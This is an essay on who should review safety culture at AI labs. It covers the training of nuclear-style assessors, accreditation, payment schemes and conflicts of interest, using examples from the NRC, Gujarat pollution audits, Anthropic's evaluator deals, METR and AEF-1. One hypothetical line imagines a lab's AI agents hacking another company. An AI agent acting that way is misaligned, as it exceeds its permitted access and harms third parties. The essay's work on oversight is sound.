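Reviewers need training to notice, for example, that the night shift didn't answer a questionnaire, and to know what to do about it. Nuclear power has the most developed system for deciding which reviewers have had enough training. There are proposals to accredit AI auditors, but they were written mostly with technical auditors in mind.

### What "independent" means at a nuclear plant

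The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, defines two kinds of safety culture assessment in its *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026). In an independent assessment, the assessors are qualified people who have no direct authority over the areas they evaluate and have not been responsible for them. They may work for the same company, for example at its head office or another plant. In a third-party assessment, the assessors belong to neither the company nor the plant's operators. The company can provide a liaison to find documents and book rooms, but the liaison doesn't join the team.

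The NRC does not define self-assessment alongside these two. The word generally means a review in which staff examine their own area, which would meet neither definition. At Larkfield, a release team that filled in a checklist about its own meetings would be assessing itself. If Larkfield sent security staff from another office to assess the release team, the NRC would call that independent. Only a team of outsiders would count as a third party. So when a lab announces an "independent" culture review, the reviewers may still be its own employees.

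The NRC expects more independent assessors as a plant's safety record gets worse. It grades safety problems from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red (high). After one yellow, it may ask for an independent culture assessment if its inspectors find that a weak safety culture contributed significantly to the problem and that the plant hadn't recognised this. After several yellows or one red, it expects a third-party assessment and normally does some of its own assessment too. A lab could copy this scale without a regulator. For example, it might send colleagues from another office after a missed alert, and bring in outsiders after its AI agents hack another company.

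### How the NRC trains its own assessors

The NRC has two grades of safety culture assessor. Ordinary assessors work under a senior one, who can lead the culture team on an inspection. The NRC's *Safety Culture Assessor Training and Qualification Journal* (2020) lists what each must do:

| Activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Study how the nuclear industry and the NRC approach safety culture | 16 |
| Study surveys and how to judge their quality | 6 |
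| Study assessment methods | 18 |
| Read reports of earlier inspections at troubled plants | 18 |
| Study whether staff feel free to raise concerns, and what the NRC does when they don't | 24 |
| Take notes at interviews or focus groups during an inspection, and lead at least one | 40 to 80 |
| Critique real assessments by outside teams | 24 |
| Senior only: study theory and research on culture | 40 |
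| Senior only: shadow the leader of a culture team | 120 |

Training for the lower grade takes roughly five to six working weeks, including a two-day course on running focus groups. The senior grade takes about five more weeks, including short courses on leadership and communication. Candidates who aren't already qualified inspectors also take parts of the basic inspector training. The reading for senior assessors includes Schein on the levels of culture and the survey of nuclear plants by Morrow and colleagues.

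Candidates must then show that they can use all this in the field. Candidates for ordinary assessor interview with a senior assessor and the head of the NRC's safety culture staff. Candidates for senior assessor go before a board that includes at least two senior assessors, and must already have worked on an inspection as a qualified assessor.

The NRC generally expects senior assessors to have specialised education and experience in safety culture, human factors or organisational factors. They can meet this through a degree in the social or behavioural sciences, inspection work, or both. The NRC can also waive parts of the training for people who already have the skills. This makes it easier to find assessors, but an assessor's title doesn't show whether they have studied human behaviour for six years or a few weeks.

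Six hours on surveys is also very little. It might teach an engineer why a low response rate matters, but probably not how to work out whether a difference between two teams is more than noise. The NRC deals with this by having the lead assessor check that the assessors collectively have 11 kinds of knowledge and skill, under Inspection Procedure 95003, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4* (2022). Most concern methods, such as choosing a sample, interviewing without steering the answers, observing behaviour in a repeatable way, and analysing survey data. The others include theories of organisational and human behaviour, research on safety culture, and the ability to combine results into defensible conclusions. Reactor engineering isn't on the list. The assessors work alongside inspectors who know the plant, so the NRC treats courses on reactor systems as extremely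 desirable but optional.

### How the NRC checks an outside team

When a troubled plant hires a third-party team, the NRC examines the team's work, if possible beginning before the team starts. It asks for the members' names and qualifications, their questionnaires and interview guides, and a sample of their notes. It then checks whether:

- any member works for the plant;
- the people who designed the assessment and analysed the results have suitable education or experience, particularly at nuclear facilities;
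- someone has expertise in surveys, if the team ran one;
- someone understands the technical areas under review;
- the team covered every kind of staff, including contractors, support departments and senior managers at head office.

The NRC looks for a response rate of 60% to 70% for an online or postal survey, and 80% if the team hands out forms in person to the whole site. The team should also be able to explain why any group responded at a much lower rate than the others. The NRC disregards comparisons with other sites or industries unless the plant can show they are relevant. A consultancy that told Larkfield it had scored "above the technology average" would have to produce the data behind that average.

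If the outside team did poor work, the NRC does more of the assessment itself. It might interview a department that the team missed, or start again with a full assessment. A plant that hires a weak team therefore risks a longer inspection, which gives it a reason to choose a competent one, even if that team has no licence.

AI labs have no inspector who would redo a bad safety culture review, so if a lab hired a team that interviewed only managers, outsiders might never find out. This is the best argument for accrediting reviewers in advance.

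### From separate observations to one finding

Reviewers also need a procedure for combining their separate observations into a joint finding. The NRC, in its guidance for full assessments, requires at least two assessors to judge each trait of a safety culture independently, using at least two methods. It calls an insight valid when different methods give consistent results, and reliable when different people reach consistent results. For example, two assessors might each lead a focus group with randomly chosen people from the same department. If the groups gave conflicting accounts, the lead assessor could add interviews or observations instead of averaging the two accounts.

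The assessors and the technical inspectors work at the same time, so each group can follow up on the other's findings. An inspector who sees a long-neglected pump can tell the assessors, who ask why nobody fixed it. An assessor who hears that operators don't trust a procedure can ask an inspector to read it. At least one person from each area helps group the causes of a plant's decline at the end. At Larkfield, the AI researcher might find that staff had skipped the same test before three launches, and the sociologist could find out who had decided to skip it and how they understood that decision.

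Agreement between two assessors is weaker evidence if they had the same training, which is another reason to pair reviewers from different fields.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a smaller version of this as a service. Its Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) have advised member states on nuclear plants since 1982, according to the *OSART Guidelines* (2022). In 2016 the agency published the *OSART Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA) Guidelines* for culture assessments linked to this programme. The IAEA's *ISCA review mission* describes teams of at least two safety culture experts, with more at larger organisations. They stay for two to three weeks, discuss findings with senior managers throughout, and deliver a detailed report soon afterwards.

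Two experts would be too few for Larkfield. If it had 12 departments and both experts had to assess each one independently, they would have little more than a day per department, even in a three-week visit. The IAEA's follow-up is easier to copy. The agency typically sends a mission back after 18 to 24 months to see what has happened to its recommendations. If some of the same reviewers return, they learn which of their advice worked, which they can't learn from a training course.

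Nuclear assessors also had to agree on what to look for. Caroline Pike of the IAEA explains in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that the industry had several sets of guidelines with similar aims but different structures, which could make safety culture harder to measure and assess. The IAEA started to harmonise them in 2016, three decades after Chernobyl. Examiners of AI reviewers would have the same problem from the start, because they couldn't mark a candidate's judgement of a release meeting without some agreement about what makes such a meeting good.

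### Who counts as qualified to review an AI lab

Brundage and colleagues include governance but not behavioural science in their core list of expertise for auditors, although the same paper expects auditors to assess safety culture periodically. An expert in governance would know which committee ought to approve a release, but might not be able to get a nervous contractor to explain why she closed an alert.

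*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers who could check whether a lab follows its own safety framework. The candidates are the Big Four accounting firms, organisations that evaluate AI models, consultancies, AI audit firms, security auditors, law firms, or some combination of these. For a minimal review, the paper suggests one of the Big Four. A more ambitious review would add an evaluation organisation such as METR, and the most comprehensive would combine a Big Four firm with experts in particular fields.

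These suggestions make sense for a compliance audit, which depends heavily on tracing documents and testing controls, as accountants routinely do. None of the seven options is a team of psychologists or sociologists, though "domain experts" could include some. But Homewood and colleagues mention that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers, and a behavioural scientist would be the obvious person to deal with that.

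The third draft of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Homewood and colleagues, recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their safety frameworks. This too is a question about following rules. Someone could be well qualified to answer it, or to test a model for dangerous capabilities, without knowing how to judge a safety culture, so an evaluator who meets European requirements isn't necessarily qualified to review a lab's culture.

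### A licence would shrink a small pool

Brundage and colleagues propose raising standards through an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers of certification, specialty endorsements, and real consequences for bad work. They also want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, though raising standards and growing quickly conflict, at least at first.

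Suppose 40 people apply to serve as AI specialists on review teams, and 24 of them would do the job well. If an exam passes 90% of the good candidates and 25% of the weak ones, about 22 good and 4 weak candidates get a licence, and the weak share falls from 40% to about 15%. But if half of the 26 licence holders have disqualifying ties to a lab, only 13 remain. Twelve labs that each wanted two AI specialists a year would need 24 in total, so nearly all 13 would have to do two reviews a year. Without the exam, 20 people without such ties would be available, but about eight of them would be weak.

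Weak reviewers are probably a bigger problem than delays. A lab can postpone a review by three months, but a bad review that clears a dangerous lab may mislead people for years. There is also some evidence that training affects results. In the factory audits that Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed, less trained teams recorded fewer violations. Yet a licence based on the wrong exam could be worse than none, because labs would cite the certificate. The NRC's training journal details topics and hours, but contains no evidence that assessors who complete the training reach more accurate findings.

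How strict a licence can be also depends on the experience it requires. The NRC wants third-party assessors with experience of culture assessments, particularly at nuclear plants. If an AI licence required that experience at AI labs, almost nobody would qualify. An accreditation body could instead grant waivers, as the NRC does, and count work at a refinery or an airline as equivalent for someone who had also learned how labs train and release models. The tiers that Brundage and colleagues propose would also help. Newcomers could get a provisional certificate to work under supervision, then a full one after two reviews.

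The specialty endorsements may be the most useful part of the proposal. With a single licence, a sociologist might fail for not knowing how to test a model, and an AI researcher for not knowing how to run a focus group. An endorsement for behavioural assessment would let the sociologist qualify in her own subject. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, set a precedent in its guide to evaluating safety culture (2015), which treats the team leader, the executive, the safety culture expert and the ordinary members as separate roles.

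#### A board to oversee the auditors

An organisation would have to write the exam and revoke licences. Brundage and colleagues call for an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would have the final say on the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. As a non-profit, it could in theory keep up with the industry better than a government department.

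For culture reviews, such a board could do part of what the NRC does at nuclear plants. It might pick one review in five, read the interview notes, check who was left out, and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Reviewers would have to keep their notes in good order, since they wouldn't know which reviews the board would pick.

A board set up to oversee technical auditors could also do harm. Its members might know a lot about testing models and want culture reviewers to produce the same kind of evidence, such as a score out of 100. Brundage and colleagues worry about auditing turning into a checkbox exercise, and culture is especially easy to reduce to checkboxes. At least two board members should therefore have assessed safety culture themselves. A board with government backing would take time to create, so funders could begin with another of the paper's proposals, which is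 to pay for independent analysis of audit quality and publish the results.

### One lead reviewer, several contractors

A lead reviewer can subcontract work that needs other expertise, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. This lets a small pool of experts cover more reviews, because a statistician can spend a week on each of several reviews instead of three months on one.

The review depends heavily on who leads it. An accounting firm would organise the interviews and documents well, but might check whether the company has an escalation form instead of whether bad news reaches the release committee. An AI evaluation group would understand the bad news but might have nobody who has assessed a company's culture. The NRC (2021) recommends that a qualified safety culture assessor lead the team for a separate inspection of whether staff feel free to raise concerns. A lab should likewise choose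 a lead reviewer who is qualified in culture, whichever firm holds the contract.

Reviewers hired as contractors can also lose control of their findings. Suppose a psychologist spends 20 days at Larkfield, reports that contractors there keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, and moves on to her next client. Two months later, the published report mentions only "opportunities to improve communication with contractors". Similarly, Vaughan and Hess's explanation of NASA's weak safety organisation dropped out of a chapter while they were away. To guard against this, Inspection Procedure 95003 calls for the NRC to include money in its contractors' contracts for reviewing the final report and agreeing to it. With such a contract, the psychologist would have paid time to read the last draft and could refuse to sign it.

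### Minimum qualifications for three roles

Larkfield has to choose its reviewers before any accreditation programme exists. The list below adapts the nuclear requirements to three of the roles on its team.

| Role | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | Has worked on one full safety culture assessment and shadowed the leader of another | The NRC requires both of senior assessors |
| Lead reviewer | Has led an investigation of similar size | The NRC wants proof of leadership in comparable work |
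| Lead reviewer | Passes an oral exam before two experienced assessors and an AI researcher | The NRC uses a board to test judgement; the AI researcher checks that the candidate can follow a technical dispute |
| Behavioural scientist | Has a research degree in a social or behavioural science, or equivalent published work | The NRC accepts such a degree as one route to the senior grade; Brundage and colleagues' core list leaves the subject out |
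| Behavioural scientist | Has designed and analysed a workplace survey | The NRC expects survey expertise on any team that runs one |
| Behavioural scientist | Has run interviews or focus groups in the past five years | The NRC uses the same period for recent experience |
| Behavioural scientist | Has spent two weeks learning how a lab trains, tests and releases models | The NRC strongly encourages assessors to study reactor systems |
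| AI specialist | Has trained or tested large models in the past two years | Brundage and colleagues require deep expertise in AI; the NRC wants technical knowledge on the team |
| AI specialist | Has taken notes at ten interviews and led one under supervision | The NRC has new assessors learn this way |
| AI specialist | Passes a security check | Homewood and colleagues recommend vetting reviewers much as a company vets new staff |

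Two of these requirements are stricter than the NRC's. The NRC would accept a behavioural scientist who had learned on the job, but its assessors can also draw on colleagues and years of earlier inspections, which Larkfield's reviewers would not have. The limit for the AI specialist is two years rather than the NRC's five because someone who last tested a model five years ago would never have worked with agents like Larkfield's. The limit would exclude some good people, so a lab that couldn't find anyone else should be able to waive it and explain why.

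Third parties can pose a real security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But a lab could also use the security check to reject a reviewer it found inconvenient. To guard against this, Larkfield could have an outside firm do the checking and report only whether each person passed.

The staff representative and the critic shouldn't have to meet the academic requirements. A former night-shift contractor might fail an exam on sampling and still know which people nobody else had thought to interview. But she would be asking former colleagues about painful events, some of which she may have lived through, so she should get the same interview training as the AI specialist before she starts.

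## Who appoints and pays the reviewers, and which ties disqualify them

A qualified reviewer can still go easy on a lab that chose her, pays her or employs her friends, so each of these pressures needs its own rule. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, but it can examine only the labs that give it access.

### Four threats to an honest judgement

Suppose that Larkfield's chief executive invites three firms to bid for the safety culture review, and the one known for blunt reports doesn't get the contract. Nobody has bribed anyone, and the winning firm may believe everything it writes. But Larkfield has still picked the reviewers most likely to approve of it, and the rejected firm has learned that blunt reports can lose it contracts.

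Payment adds pressure on reviewers once the work begins. Serious proposals rule out a fee that depends on the result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still think future work or access depends on favourable findings. In the factory audits described earlier, teams recorded fewer violations when the factory paid them.

Other business with the lab can matter more than the review fee. A consultancy that earns $500,000 from the review and $20 million from selling Larkfield's models to its own clients will worry mostly about losing the $20 million. Shares have a similar effect. A reviewer who owns $300,000 of Larkfield shares would lose $15,000 by signing a harsh report that lowered the price by 5%.

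Personal ties and beliefs can bias a reviewer who has no financial ties to the lab. She may share a house with someone on Larkfield's safety team. Or she may think that Larkfield is the most responsible lab and that a damning report would therefore mainly help a worse competitor. A reviewer who thinks nobody should be building these models may be too harsh.

In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), written after the Enron scandal, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that most biased audits come from unconscious self-serving bias rather than corruption. Self-serving bias is the tendency to find the conclusion that suits us more convincing. In one experiment, participants played the buyer or the seller of a company, or an auditor working for one of them. Everyone had the same information, but the sellers' auditors valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors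 did, even in private estimates that the researchers rewarded for accuracy. These auditors had only a hypothetical relationship with their clients, so years of personal contact and repeat contracts would probably make the bias worse.

The bias has the most effect when evidence is ambiguous, as much of the evidence in a culture review is. For example, the AI researcher on Larkfield's review team judged 11 of the late safety findings to be serious. If she hoped to work at Larkfield one day, she might give the company the benefit of the doubt on five borderline findings and count only six as serious, and she could defend each decision.

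Bazerman and his co-authors also noted that people weigh immediate consequences more heavily than distant ones. A critical report upsets the client right away, while a lenient one may harm strangers years later, or not at all. Telling reviewers to be objective is unlikely to help much, since they already think they are. The alternative is to change who chooses and pays them, which researchers have tested in the field.

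### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many factories have to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factories traditionally chose and paid these auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, the control group, carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

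- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent agencies to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors a bonus for accurate reports.

The back-checkers measured the same chimneys and waste pipes as the auditors, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions. They found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported about 7% of plants in the control group as over the limit, when the true share was about 59%.

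Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants then polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which were most likely to face severe penalties if the regulator learned the truth. Accurate reports probably reduced pollution partly because the regulator had the power to act on them.

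The experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment and back-checks each contributed, because auditors in the treatment group got all three. The new system would discourage both deliberate misreporting and unconscious bias, but the experiment tested misreporting more, since an auditor who keeps reporting readings just under the limit is probably making some of them up.

#### What a handful of labs could copy

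Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because it works even with one lab. Before anyone chooses the reviewers, Larkfield could put $1 million into an account that a university or foundation controls. That institution would pay the reviewers on a fixed schedule, and Larkfield couldn't get the money back if it disliked their draft.

Random assignment of teams soon runs out of candidates. Suppose six teams in the world can do the work. Two have disqualifying ties to Larkfield, and Larkfield may reject one more without giving a reason, which leaves three in the draw. If the team that did the last review has to sit out, only two remain, and Larkfield could get to know both. It would be better to draw individual reviewers from a list of perhaps 40 people, within categories such as sociologists and AI researchers. This would also make it harder for a whole team to build its business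 around one client.

Back-checks need more adaptation. Inspecting a chimney doesn't change its emissions, but a contractor whom one reviewer has already interviewed may give the next one a more polished answer or refuse to repeat the interview. A second team could still count the late safety findings again, reread a sample of interview notes, and talk to 20 randomly chosen people whom the first team never met. If most of the 20 described the company very differently from the first team's account, the first team would have to explain the discrepancy.

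The accuracy bonus used in Gujarat would not suit reviews of AI labs. Back-checkers in Gujarat could measure the right answer, but at an AI lab a bonus would reward reviewers for agreeing with whoever checks them, and both teams could easily settle on the same convenient but wrong answer.

### Two reviews of one railway

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. That spring, the railway hired a nuclear services arm of the engineering group Atkins to review its safety culture. A retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme led the work. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates the railway, did its own 60-day assessment and published the report in August.

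The two reviews had almost opposite weaknesses. Norfolk Southern's managers picked Atkins and could give it more work, so the consultants had reasons to stay on good terms with them. Consultants in that position can still be useful, because managers may tell them about problems they would hide from a regulator, and the consultants can stay to help fix them.

The regulator was independent of Norfolk Southern but not of the events under review. It didn't need the railway's goodwill or money, and it could inspect track and equipment without an invitation. It criticised the railway for often aiming only to meet the minimum federal requirements, which is a serious criticism of a safety culture, but the federal government had set those minimums. The regulator had also been overseeing the railway before the derailment, so a report that blamed weak rules or inadequate inspections would have embarrassed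 it.

The two teams had different powers and tasks, so the comparison can't show which judged the railway more accurately. It does suggest that a lab shouldn't expect a single review to both help its managers improve and give the public an independent verdict. Larkfield could hire consultants to help its managers, as long as it didn't present their report to the public as independent.

### Anthropic picks a business partner

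On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as the first. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. The listed tasks are technical, such as attacking models to find weaknesses and testing safeguards. But the announcement also describes embedded evaluators more broadly as people who can talk to staff, follow decisions and assess how a company operates. This is close to a safety culture review.

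Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources and plans to use several funding arrangements until those exist. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

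The fee is probably a smaller problem than Accenture's other ties to Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a shared investment in a centre for designing new products. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty's evaluators found that Anthropic was careless, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues use and recommend to clients.

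On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and no payment or reward should depend on its findings.

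On the published facts, Accenture fails the condition about other business. It may well meet the other two, since nobody has reported that Anthropic owns part of it or ties its fee to results. The letter's minimum conditions also let a lab choose its evaluator and pay it directly, so they would not have ruled out the arrangements that Gujarat's reformers replaced.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's own test. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can pass this test more easily. Its revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of that. But the managers who run the joint business group may still depend heavily on Anthropic.

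Accenture has advantages too. It is large enough to withstand losing a client, knows how businesses use AI in practice, and has a reputation to protect in many other industries. These advantages count for more in technical tests than in a culture review. If Faculty reported that a filter blocked 97% of dangerous requests, another evaluator could repeat the test, but it would be much harder to check a statement that Anthropic's staff "generally feel able to raise concerns".

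Anthropic and OpenAI decide who carries out the reviews, regardless of who pays, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this makes experts concerned about evaluators' independence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

### METR's money and METR's friends

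METR, which started work inside Anthropic in October 2026 with six people, has a much stricter rule about money. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

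METR can afford the stricter rule. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR raised $71 million in six months. The labs still give it large amounts of free computing, along with access to unreleased models and internal records, which it can't buy elsewhere. METR could probably have paid for the roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation, which is less than 1% of the $71 million, but it could not have bought access to OpenAI's offices.

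Critics of METR have made two accusations, which need different evidence. One is about where its donors' money comes from. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Anthropic shares given away by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations that support METR. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares did not go to his organisation.

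Neither organisation appears on METR's public list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, whose donors are harder to trace. Even if Bass were right, that wouldn't show that the money influences METR's findings. A foundation with Anthropic shares loses money when Anthropic's value falls, but METR's donors presumably want it to find dangers. METR could settle part of the argument by publishing which of its large donors hold significant stakes in the labs it examines.

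The other accusation is that METR's staff are too close to people at AI companies. METR disclosed in a report, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stand aside under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Infobae adds that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that several funders are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has spent heavily on reducing the risks of AI.

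These ties have benefits. Former lab employees know where to look, and an engineer may speak more freely to someone she has met before. Concern about AI risk could also make METR harder on a lab. But the ties are more worrying for a culture review than for a test of a model, because the reviewers are judging people. A METR researcher who had lunch with Anthropic's safety staff every week might read a log of an agent's actions objectively, but she would find it harder to write that the staff had stopped objecting to rushed launches.

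SE Gyges also complains that METR has too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Refusing money solves neither problem.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

Several evaluators, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Brundage and colleagues report that the standard rules out payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Each evaluator must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

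Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, has an *Independence and Transparency Policy* and discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies. Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with the AEF-1 standard, but METR would have refused these gifts. Two evaluators can therefore both follow the standard and still have very different ties to the labs.

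Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, but disclosure has limits. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high gave inflated advice, and inflated it further when they had to disclose the arrangement. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not by enough. Similarly, a reader who learns that 32% of an evaluator's money came from a lab's employees doesn't know how much to adjust the findings.

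Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 misses most of the ties that matter. He imagines a brother and sister, Andy and Ann, who found an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives Ann his shares and starts an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that he won't be invited back if his report is critical.

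In Bak-Coleman's reading, AEF-1's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers, and AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He also finds it too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. He argues that it does not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies and can't address the fear of losing future access.

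Most of these gaps look fixable, and the one on job offers is probably the most urgent. In her post, Barnes mentioned "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies as an obstacle to METR's recruiting. If a reviewer could multiply her salary by joining Larkfield, the hope of an offer might influence her more than any fee. Reviewers' dependence on the lab for future access is harder to fix, because no standard for evaluators can force a lab to let them back in. The organisations bound by AEF-1 also belong to the forum that wrote it, which is awkward, though nobody else had produced a standard first.

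### Shares, old jobs and the 20% client

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and everyone else involved should disclose any they hold. They want cooling-off periods, of unspecified length, for people moving in either direction between a lab and an auditor. They also want auditing strictly separated from consulting, and public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

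Because experts are scarce, they would let a recent lab employee work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, as long as someone else leads. To keep the lead from being only a front for the subcontractor, they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which seems to have improved financial audits. They leave some questions about shares open. Many AI labs are private, so a former employee may be unable to sell her shares quickly, and almost anyone with a pension may own a little of a lab through an index fund.

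The authors have ties of their own. Several work for METR or other evaluators, and Fortune (2026) describes AVERI's founder as a former policy chief at OpenAI. They know the practical problems, but rules excluding most former lab staff would disqualify many of them.

An evaluator should also avoid depending on one client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Suppose that an evaluator has an income of $5 million a year and Larkfield offers it a $1 million engagement:

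$1 million ÷ $5 million = 20%

This is over both limits. The evaluator would need an income of about $6.7 million to stay at 15%, or $10 million to stay at 10%. It could instead accept at most $750,000 from Larkfield under the 15% limit, or $500,000 under the 10% limit, which might mean talking to fewer people. If it took $1 million from each of three labs, each lab would still provide 20% of its income, and the industry as a whole would provide 60%.

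Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may struggle to stay below 10% or 15% because there are so few frontier labs, and that a higher limit might be necessary. A higher limit would let small evaluators take part, but it would also allow the dependence that the rule is meant to prevent. Paying evaluators from a pool avoids this problem, provided the lab has no say in who gets the money.

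For a culture review, the rules should cover more than the lead, because every interviewer decides what to ask next and what to write down. Larkfield could use these:

| Tie | Rule for Larkfield's team |
|---|---|
| Shares or options in Larkfield | Disqualifies anyone who interviews staff or signs the report |
| Shares in a rival lab | Disqualifies the chair; others disclose them and don't see product plans |
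| Shares through a broad index fund | Disclose |
| Worked for Larkfield in the past two years | Disqualifies, except for the staff representative |
| Applying for a job at Larkfield, or considering an offer | Disqualifies at once; no job there for a year after the report |
| Employer sells to Larkfield, or sells its products | Disqualifies if the business is significant |
| Partner, close relative or housemate at Larkfield | Disqualifies |
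| Friends or former colleagues at Larkfield | Disclose; someone else interviews them |
| Strong public views about Larkfield or AI | Disclose; include someone who disagrees |

The two-year cooling-off period applies only to Larkfield because the team's AI specialist must have trained or tested large models in the past two years. If it covered every lab, almost nobody could meet both requirements.

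The staff representative needs an exception because her recent work at Larkfield is what makes her useful. If she still owns shares that she can't sell, the report should say so, and another reviewer should check her interview notes.

The rule on beliefs is deliberately weak because a team with no opinions about AI would probably know nothing about it. If the critic thinks Larkfield should close and the AI researcher thinks it is the best of the labs, each has a reason to check the other's evidence. That makes them more useful than two people who claim to be neutral.

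### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the reviewed company, but recommend none yet because there is so little evidence. They wanted progress by the end of 2026. Philanthropy has advanced fastest. METR raised $71 million in six months, enough to fund nearly six $1 million culture reviews at each of 12 labs.

Philanthropy's main weakness is that much of the money for AI safety comes from people who got rich from technology, including AI. As the labs become more valuable, more potential donors will own parts of them. Donors can also lose interest, or prefer reviewers who share their view of which risks matter. A fund could refuse money from anyone with a large direct stake in a lab, as METR refuses donations from lab employees, but its budget would probably be smaller.

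In a pooled fund, all the labs would pay into one account and an independent board would choose the reviewers. This option is the closest to the Gujarat audit scheme. At $1 million a review, annual reviews of 12 labs would cost $12 million. If the labs paid in proportion to revenue and the two largest earned 70% of the total revenue, those two would provide $8.4 million. Either could threaten to leave the fund when it disliked a report. To prevent this, the labs could pay for five years in advance, with no refunds. Labs could still refuse to join, and a voluntary fund would tend to attract the companies with the least to hide.

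A government could make every lab pay for reviews and appoint the reviewers itself. This would address both selection and payment, but ministers may want a national champion to look good, or a company that has annoyed them to look bad. Budgets also change after elections. Some staff, such as a contractor whose visa the government can cancel, might be less open with reviewers paid by the state. A separate agency with several years of guaranteed funding would reduce these problems, much as central banks have some protection from politicians.

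Governments can also require outside examination without paying for it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, labs whose models could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune. Free access saves the evaluators money but doesn't cover their salaries, and the provision concerns models rather than the people who build them.

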